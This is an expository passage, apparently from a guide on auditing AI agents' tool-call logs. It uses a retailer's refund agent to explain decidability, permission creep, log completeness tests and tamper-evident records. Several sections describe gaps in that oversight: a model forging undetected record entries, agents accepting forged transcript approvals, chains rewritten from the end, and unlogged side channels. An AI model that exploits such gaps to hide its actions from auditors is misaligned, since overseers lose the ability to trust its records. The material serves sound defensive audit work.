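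### Rules that the log cannot decide

A test can end in compliance, a violation or an undecidable result. An undecidable result is easy to mistake for a violation when the log contains no approval for this order. The agent broke the rule if the log records every approval, but if the retailer never logs approvals, the order may still have been approved.

Nian and colleagues state that a rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from every step that could supply it. For the third rule in the table, those steps are the refunds and the approvals.

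An auditor can decide a rule only if the records together supply every field the rule needs. The fields may come from different records, such as the amount from one and the approval from another. In symbols, if F is the set of needed fields and F₁, F₂, … are the sets of fields that survive for each relevant step, the rule is decidable only if F ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …. If a needed field survives for none of these steps, it is missing from the union, so the rule is undecidable.

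The argument applies to every rule that needs the missing field. If the retailer's log has no order numbers, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the second and third rules in the table, or any later rule about orders. The auditor has to get the order numbers from somewhere else, perhaps the payment provider.

The definition is sometimes stricter than an auditor needs. If refunds on an order total €50, they comply with the third rule even if the log has no field for approvals. The auditor can therefore assess the small refunds and report only the large ones as undecidable.

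Nian and colleagues measure the overall effect as the share of rules that are decidable. Without order numbers, the retailer scores one third. But the measure gives every rule equal weight, so a company that could check all of its 20 rules except the refund limit would still score 95%. Listing the undecidable rules by name is safer.

Existing logs often lack the necessary fields. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) replayed agent logs from two research benchmarks through a monitor that checks formal rules. According to Shah and Kathrotia, those logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so rules that depended on earlier events could do little more than flag risky types of action. The monitor's general rules caught most of the attack sequences but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. Companies may keep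 better logs than benchmark designers, but an auditor should check that the logs contain the necessary fields before relying on any rule about approvals or the order of events.

### Permitted tools and unintended purposes

Purpose is the hardest level to check because no log field reliably contains it. Arora lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss, including the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose.

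The retailer can replace part of the purpose rule with conditions that a program can check. It could require every refund to refer to a record of a complaint about a fault, a parcel reported missing or a return that the warehouse has received. The €40 payment for removing a review would then fail, because no such record exists. The evidence should come from someone other than the agent, which could otherwise enter "faulty goods" as the reason for the kettle refund and pass the check.

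Some cases will still need human judgement. A customer might call a kettle faulty because she dislikes the colour, and the agent might accept the claim. The auditor can have two people independently judge a sample of cases against the written purpose of refunds, and report how often they disagree. If they disagree often, the purpose is probably too vague to serve as a criterion. If the retailer never wrote down what refunds are for, the auditor should report a gap in the baseline rather than a violation by the agent.

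### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

Many companies want agents that can take on more varied work than refunds, and it may be impossible to list the approved actions for such work beforehand. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can reach. To summarise the open issues of one project, it needs two read-only tools. A token restricted to those two would be much safer, but the next task may be to repair some code, and the one after that may involve a different project.

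This is a good argument against a fixed list of actions, but a baseline can also specify how an agent obtains more permissions. Parkinson and colleagues propose a small set of permissions that the agent always has, a wider set that its owner allows it to request for a limited time, and a ceiling that rules out certain combinations of permissions. They call the first set the baseline, but in an audit all three would belong to the approved baseline. The auditor checks whether each temporary permission was within the owner's limits and ended on time.

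Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal. Their example ceiling forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things. The retailer's refund agent would break that rule when handling a complaint, because it reads strangers' messages, sees customers' orders and pays out money.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured the benefit of limiting permissions by task, using 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure that comes from granting everything, with riskier permissions weighted more heavily. Adding a model that predicted the permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%, but that figure includes the model's mistakes. The model withheld a necessary permission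 in 21% of the test tasks, above the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance for a system that blocks tasks. Having a model draw up permissions for each task also raises the question of who approved them.

For consequential actions, such as large payments or deletions, the baseline should require a person's approval however the agent obtained its permissions. Approval may achieve little if a company asks for it too often, because someone who approves nearly every request may stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, though most of those requests may have been reasonable. The retailer's €200 threshold keeps requests few enough for the supervisor to open each order.

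### Permission creep

Permissions tend to accumulate, even within a single task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the unnecessary permissions an agent has at each step. Suppose a task has three steps (a lookup, a refund and an email), and each needs a different permission. An agent that has all three permissions throughout has two unnecessary ones at every step, or six in total. If it gains each permission when needed but never loses it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission ends with its step, the total is zero.

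In a small test with one model and one simulated mail task, Yu and colleagues planted an instruction to send a second, unauthorised email. The agent sent that email in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. The expiry rule used perfect knowledge of what each step needed, which no real system has.

Permissions accumulate over months because developers add tools and widen the scope of access keys while nobody reviews the full set. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them, letting them expire or auditing whether they were still current when the agent used them.

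The auditor tests for creep by comparing the agent's current permissions with the last version that a named person approved. She lists both in the form Yu and colleagues use, giving each permission's tool, operation, resource and scope, and marks every entry that appears only in the current list. She needs the access keys and account settings to write the current list, because the log shows only the permissions the agent has used. If an email key also opens the company's inbox, she lists that access even if the agent has never read a message there.

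Suppose the retailer last approved the tool list on 2 March, and in October the auditor finds a fifth tool that issues gift vouchers. The change history shows that a developer added it on 14 July and that nobody approved it. Every call to that tool since then is unapproved, and approving the tool in October does not change that. The auditor should also check that approvers saw the actual permissions, because a manager who signs a list copied from the current settings also approves any changes made without approval.

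An agent's permissions can gradually expand too far even when a check finds none that are unapproved, because managers may have approved each small addition separately. Arora describes this as an agent that ends up "doing far more than anyone originally signed off on". The auditor therefore also compares the current list of permissions with the one from the last full review, and asks the owner to justify the whole difference against the agent's written purpose. This comparison would not detect an agent that starts using the same permissions differently.

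## Testing whether the log is complete

An auditor can apply the refund rules only to calls that were logged. If the log is missing one of the two €130 payments for the coffee machine, the order's refund total is too low and a split refund looks like an ordinary one. So before relying on the log, she tests whether every call has a record and whether each record has the fields she needs.

### The fields of a tool-call record

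For the refund agent, a usable record of one tool call would contain the following.

| Field | What an auditor can decide with it |
|---|---|
| Request ID, shared with the service that receives the call | Whether the call matches an entry in that service's own records |
| Task, step and time | Whether an approval or lookup came before the payment |
| Tool and full arguments | Whether the amount, order and recipient were within the limits |
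| Outcome (succeeded, failed or refused), result and reason | Whether the agent tried something that a control refused |
| Attempt number, with a link to the first attempt | Whether two similar calls are a retry or two separate actions |
| Approval ID, approver, amount covered and time | Whether the right person approved this payment beforehand |
| Delegation chain from the tool back to the person who started the task | Who or what was responsible |
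| Versions of the model, prompt and approved baseline | Which rules applied, and whether behaviour changed after an update |
| Process ID and sequence number | Whether records are missing between two others |

Links between log entries matter when an agent retries a call. Suppose a €40 refund times out and the agent sends it again. If the log links the two attempts, the auditor knows to check whether the provider paid once or twice. Otherwise she sees two €40 refunds and cannot tell whether the second was a retry or a response to another complaint. According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as distinct phases.

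Commercial products differ widely in what they record. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the log of an agent that handles incidents in cloud systems. The log has separate records for the start and end of each tool call, linked by a call ID, with the arguments and the result. A start without an end suggests that the call hung or crashed. Approvals and handoffs between agents have their own event types, and the log records which model was used for each model call. The documented fields do not include a prompt version or a policy version.

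Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes the audit log of a platform for running agents. The log deliberately excludes tool arguments to keep customers' data out. An auditor who had only this log could count the retailer's refunds but could not check any of them against the €200 rule. Solace also records a tool call only after the tool returns, so a crash after a payment but before the log is written could leave the payment unrecorded.

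Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even a detailed log may provide too little evidence. They also warn that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. For example, "success" might mean that the tool replied in one system and that the money arrived in another.

### Four measures of coverage

Nian and colleagues define measures that separate missing records from missing fields. Let S be the steps of a task that matter under the policy, and C the steps in S for which the log holds at least one field. For a step s, let N(s) be the fields needed to reconstruct what it did, and R(s) the fields the log preserves for s.

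Suppose the log of the coffee machine task is missing the refused €260 call and the arguments of the two payments, and identifies the customer only in the email record. Each call needs four fields: tool, arguments, result and time. Each responsibility chain has three links, from the tool to the agent to the customer. The task has four phases: inquiry, refused attempt, payment and email.

| Measure | Formula | Coffee machine log |
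|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | \|C\| ÷ \|S\| | 5 ÷ 6 = 83% |
| Record fidelity | Average over C of \|N(s) ∩ R(s)\| ÷ \|N(s)\| | (1 + 1 + ¾ + ¾ + 1) ÷ 5 = 90% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Observed phases ÷ all phases | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |
| Attribution completeness | Steps in S with the full responsibility chain ÷ \|S\| | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |

Record fidelity is 90%, but the missing arguments include the order number and the amount, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the refund rule in this task. Auditors should therefore report fidelity separately for each tool and name the missing fields.

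Two further measures show the size of the gaps. Gap burden is the total length of the unobserved phases, in steps or in time. Here it is one step. Phase coverage doesn't measure this length, since a log with 90% coverage could be missing one step or a thousand. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered per call, counted from the tool. The log gives two links for four of the calls, three for the email and none for the lost call, so the average is 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8 out of 3.

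Nian and colleagues acknowledge that phase coverage alone cannot show whether a missing phase never took place or was lost from the log. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues regard the problem as open. They also leave each organisation to set the minimum acceptable values, without guidance on how to choose them.

All four measures depend on knowing what really happened. An auditor who takes S from the log will always get an action coverage rate of 100%, because every action she counts has a record. She needs a list of actions from a source other than the log.

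### Reconciling refunds with the payment provider

The payment provider has such a list for refunds. The auditor gets one week of this list directly from the provider. It covers every refund call made by software on the retailer's account. She then takes the same week's refund calls from the agent log, except those the refund tool refused, which never reached the provider, and matches the two lists by request ID.

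| Count | Refund calls |
|---|---|
| Payment provider's list | 12,610 |
| Agent log | 12,480 |
| Matched by request ID | 12,455 |
| On the provider's list but missing from the log (12,610 − 12,455) | 155 |
| In the log but not on the provider's list (12,480 − 12,455) | 25 |
| Net difference (12,610 − 12,480) | 130 |

The log is missing 155 calls. Comparing only the totals would show 130 missing, because the log also contains 25 records without a counterpart. If it had contained 155 such records, the totals would have matched exactly. Coverage is 12,455 ÷ 12,610, or 98.8%.

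The auditor then looks for patterns in the 155 missing calls. If most fall within one hour, a delivery failure is likely. If most come from one version of the refund tool, the fault is probably in its code. If 120 of them used an access key that does not belong to the refund tool, another program is making refunds outside the logged route. The auditor also needs to explain the 25 extra records. Some may be calls that timed out on the way to the provider, or calls just before midnight that the provider dated to the following week. An entry for a call that never took place would be much more serious.

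She also compares the amount and order number in each of the 12,455 matched pairs, because two records with the same request ID can still show different amounts.

With 98.8% coverage, more than 1.2% of the auditor's conclusions may be unreliable, because some depend on more than one record. To detect a refund split into two payments, for example, she needs both records. If losses were random, the log would lack at least one of the two in about 2.4% of cases (1 − 0.988²). Losses are often not random, and a fault that affected only second attempts could hide nearly all split refunds while barely reducing overall coverage.

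### Refused calls and a second record

The payment provider never sees refused calls, so its list cannot show whether the log has kept a record of each one.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, fails to record some of the tool calls its model attempts. The fault is in its harness, the code that carries out the model's tool calls and writes the record of the run. The harness accepts one call per reply. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops calls with arguments it does not accept. One or the other happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and each of the resulting records looked complete.

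The researchers noticed only because their test environment kept a second record, called a ledger. A separate process logged every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. The researchers then compared the two records in both directions, much as the auditor does with the refunds. An entry found only in the ledger is missing from the harness's record, while one found only in the harness's record may have been invented.

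To test this comparison, Dai and colleagues fixed its rules before 84 runs began, then deliberately falsified copies of the runs' records. The comparison detected 29 of 30 omissions and all 19 inventions, and it reported no inventions in the 84 unaltered records. Next, a model that knew the rules tried to add false entries without being caught. It succeeded in all 35 attempts in which it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the rules required only that the ledger contain that sentence. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The retailer's auditor should likewise match refunds one to one, so that a duplicated log entry doesn't pass as genuine.

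Reading a log carefully can't replace checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues gave two AI models 14 records from which the harness had omitted one of the agent's replies, and asked whether each was a faithful account. One model judged 7 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful records. The other judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 faithful records, so neither model could tell the two kinds apart.

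*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that signatures on a log remain valid even if nobody recorded the violating action, so cryptographic protection does not show that the log is complete. According to the paper, an auditor can use one authenticated action and a complete list of what an agent was permitted to do to refute the claim that it stayed within its permissions. To support the claim, she needs independent records that would have shown any violation.

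The retailer could get a second record of refusals from the refund tool's own log, if a different team runs the tool, or from a proxy that all the agent's traffic must pass through. A proxy is useful only if the agent has no other way to connect to the outside. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the 84 runs, and no outside connection succeeded. However, their tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and their ledger still lacked the text of a run's final tool output, because the harness never sent that text back to the model.

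### Sequence gaps, seeded calls and falling volume

Reconciliation takes time and needs a cooperative outside party, so organisations also need tests that take less effort and can run continuously. One such test is to number the records. Solace gives each process a random ID and numbers its audit events consecutively from 1. If the log holds 5,188 records from one process and the highest number is 5,200, twelve are missing. The test does not detect records lost at the end, when a process crashes and no higher number follows. It also misses events that the software never tried to log, because they never received a number.

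Seeded calls test for this second kind of loss. With the retailer's permission, the auditor has the agent make harmless calls on test orders and looks for each one in the log. She should include a €1 refund, one that the tool refuses, one that succeeds on the second attempt, one with a supervisor's approval and one requested by another agent. If the refusal leaves no record, she has found a gap in the log that would otherwise look like good behaviour by the agent. A few seeded calls can show whether a type of record is missing altogether, but estimating a small rate of loss takes many more.

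An alarm on falling volume can run all year, but it must count each type of record separately. Suppose the retailer's log normally receives 60,000 records a week, of which 90 are approvals. If approvals stop arriving, the total drops by only 0.15%, which nobody would notice amid normal weekly variation. A separate count of approvals would fall from 90 to zero.

These tests do not find an agent that bypasses the logged route entirely. To look for one, the auditor asks the payment provider for every access key that can issue refunds and checks that each belongs to a known program. She also has an engineer try to reach the provider directly from the machine that runs the agent. The attempt should fail. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels among the problems that their logging design does not solve, so passing both checks makes a bypass less likely but does not rule it out.

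She should also check that logging is switched on everywhere. Operators of Solace's platform can disable audit logging for a single component. The access rules still apply, but no audit records appear. An environment variable overrides the configuration file, so if she reads only the file, she could wrongly conclude that logging is on. She can search the platform's ordinary log for the line it writes when audit logging is off.

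### OpenAI's missing audit events

For about three months, OpenAI lost whole categories of audit records without noticing. The records covered administration events on its API platform, such as creating an access key or adding a user. An auditor may need them to find out who created the key that an agent uses, although they don't include the agent's tool calls.

In its incident report, OpenAI (2026) traces the failure to November 2025, when it split one large service into several smaller ones. One new service lacked a correct value for an environment variable it needed to publish audit events, so the system dropped the events for every function that had moved to that service.

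No alarm fired because a second, unrelated fault in the publishing path had disrupted the monitoring, and because OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of audit events. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers. It opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026, and engineers found messages about failed writes to the queue that carries the events. They deployed a fix at 19:04.

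The failure affected 18 event types. Nine covered creating, updating and deleting API keys, service accounts and projects. Three covered adding, updating and deleting users, and three covered sending, accepting and deleting invitations. The other three covered updating rate limits, deleting rate limits and updating the organisation's settings.

Recovering the lost events was much harder than fixing the fault. OpenAI asked Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for detailed logs of changes to its databases, but Azure had none, and OpenAI's own change records did not cover the full history. On 22 February, OpenAI began to rebuild events from the remaining data. For all six types of update event, it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If someone had raised a rate limit in December and lowered it again in January, the rebuilt log would show only the January change.

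The actor data cannot be recovered because OpenAI had stored it nowhere else. It recorded the user, service account or key behind each event, along with details such as the IP address. A rebuilt event can show that an API key exists, but not who created it. In Nian and colleagues' terms, rebuilding raised the action coverage rate but left attribution completeness at zero for these events. OpenAI advised affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs.

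OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each event type and made publishing errors visible in its metrics. It is also adding the actor's details to its database as a second source. Customers could have found the fault earlier by creating a test key and looking for the event, or by comparing their current keys with the creation events in the log.

### What tool-call logs omit in long tasks

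Even a log with every tool call can leave out the reason for a violation. During a long task, an agent's context (the text its model can read at once) fills up, and the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Suppose a supervisor tells the agent, when it starts work on a long complaint, to refund nothing until the courier replies. Later the harness summarises the conversation, the summary omits the instruction, and the agent issues a refund. The tool-call log shows an ordinary refund, and the auditor cannot tell whether the agent ignored the instruction or no longer had it.

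Shah and Kathrotia describe compaction as one of eight state transfers, in which the harness moves information between the context, the agent's memory, the stored history and the outside world. They specify a record for each. Tool calls are one of the eight, and a tool-call log is most likely to omit these:

| Transfer | What to record | What an auditor can decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Instructions and identifiers kept or dropped; a link to the full transcript | Whether the agent still had an instruction when it acted |
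| Memory write | Source of the content, its trust label, the writer and any check | Whether a stranger's text became a stored fact |
| Consolidation (merging memories) | Original entries, their authority and any entries withdrawn | Whether a customer's claim later passed for company policy |
| Rollback (return to an earlier state) | Saved versions of files, transcript and memory; the server's cache ID; completed actions | Whether the return was complete, and which actions it left in place |
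| Delegation | Task, inputs and permissions passed on; result returned | Whether the second agent received more permissions than the first had |

Rollback can fail without the transcript showing it, because the server that runs the model caches its working state, and this cache can remain after the harness has deleted the corresponding steps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. They also cite tests in which compaction preserved on average only 17% of users' constraints, which makes an example like the courier instruction plausible.

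One test of transfer records used 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included dropped instructions, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. A log of tool calls alone was enough to detect 20 of the 120 faulty runs (16.7%), while the full set of transfer records was enough to detect 118 (98.3%). Neither produced a false alarm. An agent log in the OpenTelemetry format detected 23.3% of the faulty runs and falsely flagged 35% of the harmless ones, because it held no lasting record of approvals.

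The gap is as large as it is partly because Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in the transfers that their records cover. The results therefore do not show what share of real violations a company's tool-call log would miss, but they do show that such a log can contain everything it was designed to record and still lack the evidence for several kinds of failure.

The extra records need not take much storage or add much delay. They averaged 524 bytes each, or about half a megabyte for a thousand transfers, and the median delay was under 0.1 milliseconds for every type. The full transcripts need separate storage with restricted access. Shah and Kathrotia add that an organisation must keep the parts of a conversation that fed into an agent's memory for as long as that memory exists, which could be much longer than the AI Act's six months.

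Auditors can look for unrecorded compaction in existing logs. Microsoft's log includes the number of input tokens (the small units of text that models process) for every model call. If this number falls from 150,000 to 20,000 between two consecutive calls by the same agent in one conversation, the harness has probably shortened the context. If no record explains the drop, the log has a gap.

### Recovering what is missing

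When records are missing, the auditor first looks for copies that someone else holds. For the 155 refunds missing from the retailer's log, the payment provider can supply the amounts and times, and the order numbers if the refund tool sent them, but not the agent's earlier attempts or the model version. Nian and colleagues make the general point that later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace in any surviving record.

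An auditor can sometimes tell from a text which agent wrote it, but only if developers have prepared for this. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a secret key that shifts the probabilities with which its model chooses words, too slightly for any reader to notice. An auditor with a register of the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores each window against every key, and marks where the best match changes from one agent to another.

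In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. Three existing methods of analysis identified the responsible agent in 35% to 54% of cases on ordinary text with the agents' names intact. When all names were removed from the transcripts, they did so in at most 4.2% of cases, which rose to 21.5% to 24.5% when they could use the hidden signal.

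The signal weakens when someone rewrites the text heavily, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test it against attempts to remove or forge it. It also identifies only the author of a passage. A retailer with several agents might use it to find out which one drafted a misleading email, but not which tools that agent had called or whether anyone had approved a payment.

The auditor adds the refund data the provider can supply and recalculates each order's total. If she still cannot tell whether a supervisor approved a total above €200, she reports the approval rule as undecidable for that order and gives the dates of the gap.

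## Testing whether records could have been altered

Even a complete log can mislead an auditor if someone has altered it. Suppose an employee changes one of the coffee machine refunds in the log from €130 to €30. The order's refunds then total €160, below the retailer's limit of €200. The payment provider's list would expose this change, but it doesn't contain the refused €260 call or any supervisor's approval. For those records, the auditor has to find out who could have altered them and whether an alteration would leave a trace.

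### Who can change the log

The auditor starts by listing every account that can write to the log, change or delete its entries, or switch it off. The list covers the agent's own account, administrators' accounts and any software that makes backups or deletes old data. Two controls in NIST SP 800-53 can serve as criteria. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that AU-9 covers protecting audit information against unauthorised changes and deletion, and that AC-5 covers separation of duties. For instance, a developer who maintains the refund tool should not be able to delete its log entries.

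Auditors can easily overlook the agent's own access to its logs. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple text file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. Blocking one tool's access to that file may not be enough. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents and found that access checks were built into individual tools, so a file change that the file tool blocked could still be made through the command line. When resuming a session, all three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a genuine user message, so a forged approval could mislead the agent as well as the auditor.

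For this reason, a component outside the agent's permissions should make the record. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write to a store that the agent cannot modify, but their design does not address an operator who can rewrite the store, so it would not protect the retailer's log from the retailer's own administrators. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log, a public list that outsiders can check. The payment provider would then sign a receipt for each €130 refund, and neither the agent nor the retailer could forge one. The scheme works only with services that agree to issue receipts.

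The auditor should test the permissions as well as read them. On a test copy of the system, she should have an engineer use the agent's account to try to edit an old entry, delete another and stop the logging, first through each tool and then through the command line. Every attempt should fail and leave a record. Some administrator will almost always be able to do these things, so the log also needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes even if nothing prevents them.

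### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single digit gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each record stores the fingerprint of the record before it. Sharif gives the formula, here slightly simplified, as

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1)),

where SHA-256 is a common hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so its field is empty. Each fingerprint covers the whole preceding record, including the fingerprint stored there, so it depends indirectly on every earlier record.

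Here are three records from the coffee machine task. The fingerprints are invented and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Record | Content | Stored fingerprint of previous record | Fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €260 refund, refused | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | €130 refund, paid | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | €130 refund, paid | a94b | 5d20 |

If the employee changes record 2 to €30, its fingerprint becomes, say, e3f8. Record 3 still stores a94b, so an auditor who recomputes the fingerprints finds that record 2's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 3.

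The employee can repair the break by storing e3f8 in record 3, which changes that record's own fingerprint from 5d20 to 81c6. The employee must also update any later records, which a program can do in moments. The rewritten chain is consistent, so the auditor can detect the fraud only if someone else has kept a copy of 5d20. She needs the same copy to detect a change to record 3, because no later record stores its fingerprint.

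Sharif's format has another gap because it starts a new chain for each session. If the coffee machine task was one session, the employee could delete all of that session's records and the other chains would still be valid. The draft recommends storing a closing fingerprint for each session in a separate append-only system, and the auditor should check that the retailer does this.

A broken chain may be the result of a software fault rather than tampering, although Sharif's draft tells verifiers to flag it as tampering. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports measurements in which a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. In a chain, two processes might also link their records to the same predecessor. A single process should therefore do all the writing, and the auditor should rule out a software fault before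 accusing anyone.

### Keys, signatures and outside copies

A keyed hash chain is harder to rewrite because nobody can compute a valid fingerprint without the secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes tests of five kinds of tampering, run 100 times each on ten-entry logs, in which the keyed chain exposed all 500 attempts. However, the deletion test removed an entry from the middle, and none of the tests removed entries from the end. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) explains that detecting a shortened log requires a checkpoint, an authenticated record of the log's length at a given time. Even then, someone can remove entries written after the last checkpoint without being detected.

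Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the recorder signs with a private key and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Signatures expose records forged by people without the private key, but whoever holds that key can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. The recording component should therefore hold the key, and neither the agent nor the staff who handle refunds should have access to it.

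A Merkle tree summarises a batch of records in one fingerprint, called the root. The software joins the records' fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only the root is left. For four records with fingerprints f₁ to f₄, the root is H(H(f₁ ‖ f₂) ‖ H(f₃ ‖ f₄)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values. A change to any record, including the last, changes the root. To prove that one record belongs to a batch of 1,024, the retailer needs to supply only ten other fingerprints. It can therefore show the auditor one customer's refund without revealing the others.

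All of these methods work much better if the retailer deposits a recent fingerprint or root with an outside party, which is called anchoring. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) points out that chaining alone does not stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain. It proposes signing the latest fingerprint periodically or anchoring it in a separate trusted service. For high-risk systems, it suggests doing this after every privileged action, because the interval determines how much recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection.

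### Checks at each integrity level

The four integrity levels that Nian and colleagues define call for different checks.

| Level | Auditor's checks | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no protection | Compare entries with backups and with other parties' records | Any change that those copies do not reveal |
| 1: append-only | Read the storage settings and their history; try to edit and delete a test entry | Edits by an administrator who can lift the restriction |
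| 2: hash-chained | Recompute every fingerprint; compare the latest with an outside copy | Without an outside copy, a chain rewritten from any point |
| 3: signed | Level 2 checks; verify the signatures with an independently obtained public key; find out who can use the private key | Without an outside copy, a log rewritten and re-signed by the key holder |

Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protect records cryptographically. Their example of level 3 on their scale is Aegis, a gate for tool calls that signs its records. The scale does not consider who holds the key or whether an outside copy exists, so two level 3 logs can differ greatly in how trustworthy they are. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* likewise points out that even when a signed chain passes every check, an auditor cannot rule out that the operator rewrote it unless another party holds a checkpoint.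 The auditor should therefore report the level together with the key holder and the date of the last outside copy.

Times need a separate check because a chain fixes the order of records but not when the recorder wrote them. Sharif's draft requires that times never run backwards within a session and suggests comparing them with times from outside services. The auditor can compare refund times with the payment provider's. This comparison matters particularly if the agent supplies the time, since all three agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted whatever time a tool gave them. She should also check when each signing key was in use, because a signature made after the retailer withdrew the key proves little.

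### What a valid chain cannot prove

Even a valid hash chain may lack records of some events. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, cited in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a hash chain over the harness's own log exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them.

A chain also does not show that a record was true when the recorder wrote it. If the agent gave "faulty goods" as the reason for refunding a working kettle, the chain would preserve that false reason. An intruder who controls the recorder can likewise write false entries that pass every technical check.

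The end of the log remains exposed until the next anchor. The retailer's log receives 60,000 records a week, or about 360 an hour. If the retailer anchors the log hourly, an intruder who breaks in just before the next anchor could remove or rewrite about 360 records, and the chain would still match every earlier anchor. An up-to-date copy on another system would reveal the changes.

The auditor can also check whether an expected record is missing from the end of the log. In Sharif's format, each session should end with a closing record that gives the number of records in the session, though a crash can also leave a session without one. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a method for agent evaluations that commits to the set of expected records beforehand, so that a missing final record shows.

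### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a prototype for agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also stores which sources the agent had read, which code versions it used and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. The full content can go into a separate, encrypted store, while the chain holds only a fingerprint of it and basic details such as the tool's name.

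In the main tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree after every 100 records. It links the tree's root, M_t, to the preceding batch by computing R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}). If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch no longer links to anything. The recorder publishes the 32-byte value R_t on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly so that no single party can easily rewrite it.

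Bindschaedler and colleagues trace the cryptography to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey on protecting log entries written before an intruder takes over a machine. Later researchers called this property forward integrity. One way to achieve it is to compute a new key from the old one after each record and then erase the old key. An intruder who arrives at 15:00 finds only the current key and cannot forge records from 14:00. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how tree structures make tamper-evident logs efficient to check. Agent Flight Recorder uses anchoring to protect earlier entries, but like Schneier and Kelsey's design, it cannot guarantee anything written after the intruder takes over.

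Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four attacks, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. In a fork, the attacker produces a second, internally consistent history.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0 of 10 detected | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
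| Swap two records | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the final record, as in the coffee machine example. A chain without an outside copy cannot expose a consistent rewrite, so the attacker in the first three attacks evidently did not recompute the later fingerprints. The fork is the closest test of a competent rewrite of the log, and only the anchored version detected it. The Merkle tree's 10 of 10 therefore does not show that it protects against an administrator who can also replace the roots.

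The full system adds little delay or storage. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds per record, about 27 more than the 20.3 for plain logging, though Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 47.6 as added delay. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per record. About one record in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. These figures come from simulated work, but a replay of 38 actions by a real coding agent showed a similar pattern.

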